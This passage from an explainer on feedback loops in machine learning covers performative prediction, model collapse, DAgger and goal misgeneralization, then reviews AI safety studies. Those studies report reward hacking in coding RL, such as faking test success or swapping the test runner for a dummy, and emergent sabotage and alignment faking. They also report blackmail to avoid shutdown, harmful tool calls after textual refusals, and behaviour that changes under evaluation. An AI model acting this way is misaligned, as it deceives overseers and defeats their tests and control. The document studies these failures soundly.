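The lender's prediction error is lowest at θ = 1/3, where it is 0.183, compared with 0.188 at the stable point. The optimal lender predicts that 83% of group A will pay late, although only 77% do. The higher charges push more of group A into paying late, which makes the group's behaviour easier to predict, and this lowers the error by more than the overestimate raises it. The lender is optimal only in its prediction error, and the borrowers in group A are worse off.

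### When retraining converges

Suppose the lender starts by treating everyone alike, with θ = 0, and retrains after each round of loans. Then θ becomes 0.2, 0.24 and 0.248, and its distance from the stable point of 0.25 shrinks to a fifth each time.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β

Here ε is the sensitivity of the distribution, or how far it can move for each unit of change in the model's parameters. This movement is the earth mover's distance between the old and new distributions, which is the least average distance that probability must shift to turn one into the other. γ is the minimum curvature of the loss as the parameters change, so a high γ means the loss has a well-defined lowest point. β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change with the parameters or the data. Each retraining multiplies the distance to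 the stable point by at most εβ/γ. If the loss also changes by at most L per unit of change in the data, every stable point lies within 2Lε/γ of every optimum, so stable points and optima are nearly the same when feedback is weak.

If any of the conditions fails, retraining may never settle. Suppose a navigation app forecasts the probability of a traffic jam on a bridge. When the forecast is 50% or more, drivers avoid the bridge and there is no jam. When it is lower, they all take the bridge and cause one. If the app retrains daily on the previous day's traffic, its forecast alternates between 0% and 100% and is wrong every time. This problem has no stable point because the distribution jumps when the forecast crosses 50%.

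*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) removes the limit on sensitivity. Its main result is that any online algorithm whose average regret shrinks to zero converges to a stable mixture of models, no matter how the data distribution depends on the model. The learner picks one model from the mixture at random each time. A mixture is stable if no single model would have a lower loss on the data the mixture generates, which is close to saying that the learner has no regret.

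On the bridge, the app can choose at random between a forecast of 50% and one just below it. Traffic then jams on half of the days, the squared error is about 0.25, and no fixed forecast does better on those days. But drivers learn almost nothing from a forecast that is always about 50%, so stability alone doesn't make a predictor useful. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) looks for stable mixtures that a learner can reach with few deployments, which matters when every trial model affects real borrowers or drivers.

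The 2020 theory lets the distribution Q depend on the model, but it still assumes a fixed link between them, so the same model must produce the same Q whenever the engineer deploys it. Perdomo and colleagues apply the theory to loan applicants who change details such as their number of open credit lines to get a better score. The assumption holds if applicants always react to a given model in the same way. If they get better at gaming the model over the years, as spammers do with filters, the link between model and distribution changes too.

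### A bell curve refitted to its own samples

Language models alter future data by producing text that people publish. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) describes this text as indistinguishable from human writing and often impossible to keep out of later training sets. The model therefore changes P, the distribution its successors learn from, while the text that users want may stay the same.

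Shumailov and colleagues introduced the idea of model collapse, according to *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025). *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) summarises their 2024 finding that when each model trains on the output of earlier ones, successive models gradually lose information about the real data. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) uses the term "fully synthetic" for the case where each generation trains only on text from the generation before.

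The mechanism is easiest to see with a bell curve, or Gaussian, which has only a mean and a variance. Draw n numbers from the real distribution, fit a Gaussian to them, draw n new numbers from the fitted curve, fit again, and so on. The maximum-likelihood fit uses the sample's mean and the average squared distance from that mean. But the sample mean always lies closer to the sample than the true mean does. On average, this lowers the fitted variance by a factor of

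1 − 1/n

The next generation starts from the lower variance and loses the same fraction again. With n = 100, the expected variance is 37% of the original after 100 generations and 0.7% after 500.

The mean drifts at the same time, because each sample's mean differs a little from the mean of the curve that produced it. These steps shrink as the variance approaches zero, and the mean settles, typically about one original standard deviation from the true mean. The final model produces nearly that same incorrect value every time.

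Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes the bias in the variance estimate, so the expected variance stays constant. In a typical run, the variance still shrinks towards zero, but rare runs with very large variances keep the average up. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* also finds that biased estimates speed up collapse.

Rare phrases can disappear from text in a similar way. Suppose a model reproduces the phrase frequencies in its training data. A phrase that makes up one in a million has a 37% chance of being missing from a sample of a million phrases the model writes. If it is missing, later models trained only on that sample can't recover it. Real language models can combine words in ways they haven't seen, so they may lose phrases more slowly.

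### Keeping the real data

Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that collapse depends on discarding the real data. They found that it no longer occurs when each generation trains on the original real data plus the synthetic data from every earlier generation.

The bell curve shows why. If each generation adds n numbers to a growing pool, the j-th batch makes up only 1/j of the pool and can hardly move its mean. That batch multiplies the expected variance by 1 − 1/(nj²), instead of the 1 − 1/n under full replacement. These losses shrink so quickly that, for n = 100, the expected variance never falls below 98.4% of the original. The table compares this design with full replacement and with a third design in which each generation of 100 includes ten fresh real numbers.

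| Each generation trains on | Expected variance after 500 generations | Typical error of the mean, in standard deviations | Real numbers used in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 numbers from the last model | 0.7% | 1.00 | 100 |
| All real and synthetic numbers so far | 98.4% | 0.13 | 100 |
| 90 numbers from the last model and 10 new real ones | 95% | 0.22 | About 5,100 |

A small, steady supply of real data is enough to prevent collapse in this example. But the third design does worse than accumulation, despite using about 50 times as much real data, because it discards that data after one use.

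Accumulation has drawbacks too. A model fitted once to the 100 real numbers alone has a typical error of 0.10, so adding the synthetic numbers raises the error by more than a quarter. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* cites a similar finding that accumulation can produce a worse final model than real data alone. The pool also keeps growing. After 50 equal batches, only 2% of it is real, and a developer who can't train on the whole pool will use less real data with each generation.

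Researchers still disagree about how well accumulating data prevents collapse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* cites one work that finds collapse even when real and synthetic data are mixed, and another that argues accumulation only delays it. Part of the dispute is about definitions, and Gerstgrasser and colleagues warn that researchers use "collapse" in different senses. In the bell-curve example, accumulation prevents collapse if the term means that errors grow without limit, but not if it means doing worse than a model trained on real data alone.

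The reply also depends on conditions that a real developer may not meet. Gerstgrasser and colleagues assume that the original real data remain available and that synthetic data don't replace them. A developer who collects new web pages for each model and drops the old ones is closer to the design that collapses. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also left fresh real data and human filtering out of their experiments, and suggest both for future work. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) emphasizes fresh data most. It reports that collapse typically appears within a few generations if each round of training includes too little fresh data, and cites a proof that models stay stable only if the share of real data is high enough.

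### Measuring and checking machine-written text

Developers who collect text from the web therefore need to know how much of it is machine-written. To estimate this, a researcher usually has to rely on a detector that makes mistakes. Suppose a detector flags 80% of machine-written pages and 5% of human ones, and it flags 20% of all new pages. The machine-written share is then

(20% − 5%) / (80% − 5%) = 20%

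If newer models write more like people and the detector catches only half of their pages, the same 20% of flagged pages implies that 33% of all pages are model-written. The detector is also subject to distribution shift, so an engineer has to keep testing it on pages of known origin, including some by the latest models.

The harm from synthetic data depends on how it is selected as well as on its share of the training data, and developers who use it on purpose can choose what to keep. Suppose 60% of the programs a model writes are correct, and the developer runs tests that pass every correct program and 5% of the faulty ones. Of the programs that pass, 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.40 × 0.05), or about 97%, are correct. A model trained on these can do better than the one that wrote them, because the tests add information that the first model's output didn't contain. If the model grades its own programs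 and rates its faulty ones highly, the selection may add nothing.

Even a good filter can reduce variety. Suppose each number in the bell-curve example is the score of a text, and the developer keeps only the higher-scoring half. In one generation, the average score rises by 0.8 standard deviations, but the variance falls to 36% of its old value. Plain refitting with n = 100 takes about 100 generations to lose that much. After three rounds of filtering and refitting, the variance is below 5% of its original value. This loss may be acceptable for programs that only have to work, but it is more serious for fiction or for answers to questions on which people disagree.

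Another safeguard is to archive text written before language models were in wide use. This preserves human writing, but a model trained only on an archive goes out of date, as Lazaridou and colleagues' models did. Developers therefore also need recent human writing or synthetic text that someone has checked against recent facts.

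## Agents whose actions decide what data they see

A lender's model changes the data that arrive for its next round of training. An agent that acts repeatedly changes its inputs within a single task, because each action helps determine the next situation. A driving program that steers slightly too far left has to make its next decision from a position further left. If it was trained on recordings of a good driver, those recordings may contain no examples from that position.

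### How small errors add up

In imitation learning, a program records the situations an expert faces during a task and the action the expert chooses in each. A learning algorithm then fits a policy, a rule that maps situations to actions. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, pointed out that the policy influences the inputs it will later face, which violates the i.i.d. assumption engineers typically make when they treat this as an ordinary prediction problem. They showed that the resulting bound on the loss grows with the square of the task's length.

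Suppose the task has T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Let eₜ be the probability that the policy disagrees with the expert at step t, in the situations that the expert reaches at that step. The average of these probabilities is e, the error rate that an engineer would measure on held-out recordings. The proof goes as follows:

1. Until its first disagreement, the policy has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it faces the situations the expert would have faced. The probability that its first disagreement comes at step t is therefore at most eₜ.
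2. From that step on, the policy may be in unfamiliar situations and do everything wrong. At most T steps remain, and each costs at most 1 more than it would have cost the expert.
3. The expected extra cost is therefore at most T · (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_T). The sum in brackets is Te, so the bound is T²e.

With e = 0.001 and T = 100, this is 10. If each mistake affected only one step and left the policy in familiar situations, the expected extra cost would be Te, or 0.1.

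The bound of 10 is attainable. Suppose the policy takes the wrong turn at the first junction in 10% of runs, never recovers, and would have made no later mistakes on the expert's route. Its average error rate on the recordings is still 0.1%, but it loses 100 steps in a tenth of its runs, an average of 10 per run. If the risk is equal at every step, the same argument gives an average loss of about 5. In an example by Kääriäinen, a model predicts each item of a sequence from the one before, and it makes about 4.7 mistakes on average for the same error rate and number of steps. For a task of 1,000 steps, T²e is 1,000, which is the most any policy could lose, so the bound gives no guarantee at this error rate.

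### Asking the expert about the learner's mistakes

Better recordings of good driving don't solve this, because a good driver rarely visits the edge of the road. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced a method called DAgger (for "dataset aggregation") that collects the missing examples:

1. Record the expert and train a first policy on the recordings.
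2. Let the policy perform the task and store the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert which action would have been right in each of these situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole collection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the policy that does best on validation data.

The policy drives in step 2 and the expert only supplies labels, so the data include the edge of the road and how the expert would steer away from it. In early rounds the expert can take some of the actions, which keeps a poor first policy from filling the dataset with situations that a better one would never reach.

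The guarantee depends on two quantities. One is e′, the policy's error rate in the situations that it reaches itself. The other is u, the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Imagine replacing the expert with the policy one step at a time, starting at the beginning of the task. Each replacement adds at most u times the probability of a disagreement at that step, so all T replacements together add at most

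uTe′

If the expert can always recover within five steps, u is at most 5, and an e′ of 0.001 gives an extra cost of at most 0.5 over 100 steps. On a cliff road, where one wrong action ends the journey, u can be as large as T and the bound is again of order T².

DAgger makes e′ small by treating each of its rounds as a round of online learning. If the online learner's average regret shrinks to zero, the policies' average error in the situations each one encounters approaches the error of the best single policy on all the situations collected. At least one of the policies does no worse than that average. As in performative prediction, a policy is judged by its loss on the data it causes.

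After a number of rounds roughly proportional to T, the extra cost of this policy is at most uT times the best single policy's error rate, plus a constant that doesn't grow with T. The bound is therefore linear in T again, although over 100 steps the constant may exceed 0.1. The basic theorem also assumes unlimited data in each round and a strongly convex loss, which deep networks generally don't have. For the case with only a few runs per round, Ross and colleagues prove the result for a number of rounds of order T², which is 10,000 for T = 100, ignoring constants.

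If no policy in the class can copy the expert both on the open road and at its edge, the best single policy's error rate may be much higher than the original e. The method also needs an expert who is available throughout training. Ross and colleagues relied on a person for a kart-racing game, but for the video game Super Mario Bros. they used a planning program, which can label any number of situations.

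### The coin at the end of the level

An agent trained by reinforcement learning gets a numerical reward for its actions instead of an expert's labels. It collects its own experience, so its training data include the consequences of its mistakes. But the reward may not determine what the agent learns to pursue.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated this with CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points, the only reward in the game. A program generates the levels, so the agent can't memorise a route. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall.

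When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in random places, the trained agents still handled the enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. In training, "get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward in every level, so no number of such levels could distinguish the two goals. The agents would have scored very well on held-out levels of the same kind.

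Even a test with moved coins can overstate how well an agent has learned to seek the coin. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin in 59.13% of test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, because a route to the right often runs into the coin. The small difference may come only from the trained agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

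Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure, and that more variation reduced it further. Randomizing 2% of levels changes the incentive only slightly. If an agent that ignores the coin hits about 55% of randomly placed coins by accident, it misses the reward in only 0.9% of all training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough for agents to find coins anywhere.

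Varying the training data doesn't always work so quickly. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze, and the agents later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. When the cheese was placed within a larger region during training, agents still relied on its usual location, though this had become an unreliable clue, until the region was quite large.

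### Lost competence and competent pursuit of something else

An agent can fail after a shift because it can no longer act competently, for example when it gets stuck or runs into enemies. Langosco and colleagues call this a failure of capability generalization. The CoinRun agents were still skilful but pursued something other than the coin, which is goal misgeneralization. Both kinds of agent may score equally badly, but a competent agent can do more harm because its skills let it reach states that an incompetent one would be unlikely to reach.

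Langosco and colleagues make the distinction precise by comparing two explanations of an agent's path: a mixture of agents that each pursue some reward, and a mixture of arbitrary policies with no goal. They define goal misgeneralization as cases where the reward is low but the path is more probable under the first mixture. In a small grid world, a policy that went to the goal's old location had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed by this test. The probability was 6.7% for a policy that had memorised a route and got lost when its starting point changed. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, and it depends on which goals the researcher includes.

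It is also hard to tell what goal an agent has learned. The CoinRun agents might have been heading for the wall rather than going right. Langosco and colleagues tested this with a wall that the agent could pass through, and it kept going right in all 114 cases. But the part of the network that estimates future reward gave the highest value to positions just before the wall, so it had learned a different stand-in for the coin than the part that chooses actions.

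In all these cases the reward was correct, and the agents scored poorly on it after the shift. Reward hacking is a different problem, in which an agent gets a high reward without doing what the designer intended.

### Reward hacking in language-model training

Developers train language models to write code by rewarding them when their code passes tests. A model can also pass by cheating, for instance by ending the program with a success code before the tests run, or by returning an object coded to test as equal to any expected answer.

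In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They first told a model about possible ways to cheat on coding tasks, either in its prompt or by training it on synthetic documents describing them. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's production environments, where these methods worked, and tested it on unrelated behaviour. The model that had learned to cheat also sabotaged work, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share its developers' aims.

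They then tried safety training on ordinary chat prompts. The model behaved well on chat-like tests but remained misaligned on agentic tasks, in which a model takes actions with tools. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (Yudelson and Ivanov, 2026) reports that three remedies worked: preventing the hacking, using more diverse safety training, and "inoculation prompting", in which the training prompt permits or requests the hacks.

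The study has two main limits. Anthropic's model and training environments are private, so outsiders can't repeat the experiment exactly. The model also didn't have to discover the hacks unaided, and Yudelson and Ivanov report that Anthropic had great difficulty getting Claude to find them without documents or prompts. But cheating can enter training by accident. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa and Khan (2026) found that when as little as 1% of the model-written examples used to train a model contained reward hacking, the behaviour resurfaced during later reinforcement learning and spread beyond the original kind of task.

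### Replications with open models

At the UK AI Security Institute, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the main experiment with four open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. They used competitive programming problems with three available hacks, and reported the results in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. With hints in the prompt, all four models learned to cheat under most settings, even though the prompt told them not to. With about 70,000 synthetic documents instead of hints, the two Olmo models learned to cheat but the two GPT-OSS models didn't.

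Cheating didn't lead to consistent misalignment. The table shows how often each Olmo model in the document setting gave a misaligned response, in two training runs that differ only in their random seed.

| Model | Standard open-ended questions | Questions about alignment | "Monitor disruption" | "Frame colleague" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 2.5% | 5.5% | 4% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 3.5% | 7.5% | 10% | 39% |
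| Olmo 32B, first run | 2.1% | 1.5% | 9% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 2.7% | 1.5% | 15% | 15% |

Judged only by the open-ended questions, the first model would have looked almost harmless, but its rate on the last test was 65%. Cheating doesn't account for all of this, since a 7B model trained in the same way with the hacks disabled also drifted slightly towards misalignment. For the 32B model, the synthetic documents alone raised the average rate before any reinforcement learning, whereas MacDiarmid and colleagues had reported no such effect.

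Yudelson and Ivanov got a more negative result when they trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b by reinforcement learning alone, without documents about hacks, in a more varied set of coding environments. Both models learned to cheat frequently, and GPT-OSS replaced the program that runs the tests with a dummy that always reports success. The cheating partly carried over to new environments, but on the six misalignment tests from the Anthropic study, rates of misaligned behavior stayed near zero or no higher than before training. Telling the models during training that hacking was evil didn't change this.

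Both models can become misaligned, since they did when Yudelson and Ivanov trained them directly on bad examples. The difference may come from the missing documents, which could teach a model to associate cheating with a malicious character, or from the variety of hacks, which might produce a set of tricks rather than a general trait. Their training may also have been too short or poorly tuned. So far, the link from cheating to broader misalignment seems to depend heavily on the model and the training method. Neither project repeated the chat-based safety training, so neither shows whether that part of the Anthropic result holds for other models.

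### From chat training to agents

*Teaching Claude Why* (2026) bears on that question more directly. In it, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. Almost all of those models' safety training had consisted of chats without tools. The researchers concluded that this had been enough for models people used mainly in chat, but not for agents.

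Fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples similar to the tests, in which the assistant resisted a similar temptation, reduced its misalignment rate only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the assistant's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%. A much smaller set of ordinary chats, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice, did equally well.

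So safety training can transfer from chat to agents, depending on what the chats teach. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader assessment than the models trained on test-like scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included such scenarios, had a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from the test. Training on the test's distribution had made the test less informative about behavior in other situations. Anthropic ran this research on its own models, and Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that other developers may get different results. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four further failures in frontier models acting as agents, including code sabotage and helping with fraud.

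A model's words and actions can conflict within one response. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six models and found that each sometimes refused a harmful request in text while carrying it out through a tool call. With system prompts that stressed safety, 219 such cases remained. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) compares chat refusals with tool calls on 2,304 prompts. In the worst case, the model went ahead with 66% of the requests it had refused in chat. At that rate, a model that refused 95 of 100 unsafe requests in chat would still carry out about 63 of those 95 when it had tools.

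### What a test in one setting can certify

Suppose a tester draws 1,000 chat requests at random and a model handles all of them safely. With 95% confidence, the model's failure rate on such requests is at most 0.3%. To bound its failure rate as an agent, the tester has to add to that 0.3% the total variation distance between the distributions of chat and agent inputs. Every agent input contains tool descriptions that the chats lack, so the distributions don't overlap, the distance is 1, and the bound exceeds 100%.

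The chat result may still be useful evidence if behaviour in the two settings is usually correlated. But a tester has to measure that correlation on agents, and *Behavior Beyond Text* found that chat refusal rates were a poor predictor of the safety of tool calls.

Testing an agent one step at a time on recorded situations isn't enough either, for the reason Ross and Bagnell gave. Even if errors don't compound, a 0.1% chance of an unsafe action at each step gives a 9.5% chance of at least one unsafe action in 100 steps. The tester should let the agent act and count each complete run as one example. If 300 independent runs on tasks drawn from actual use contain no failure, the failure rate per run is at most about 1%, with 95% confidence. This bound applies only to the tested version of the model, tools and mix of tasks.

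The blackmail and "frame colleague" tests don't estimate a rate of this kind, because researchers wrote the scenarios to provoke misbehaviour instead of sampling them from real use. A rate of 65% proves that the behaviour exists but is weak evidence of how often users would encounter it, and a rate of zero doesn't show that it is absent. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) covers three common remedies, including inoculation prompting and later training on harmless examples. With each remedy, a model could pass standard tests but become misaligned again when the prompt contained a particular trigger.

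The test itself may act as such a trigger. Golechha and colleagues told one of their misaligned models that it was being evaluated, and its misalignment rate fell by more than when they told it to act ethically. They tried this on only two models and aren't confident in the effect. If the effect is real, the tester will have to make test runs indistinguishable from ordinary use, in addition to sampling tasks at random.
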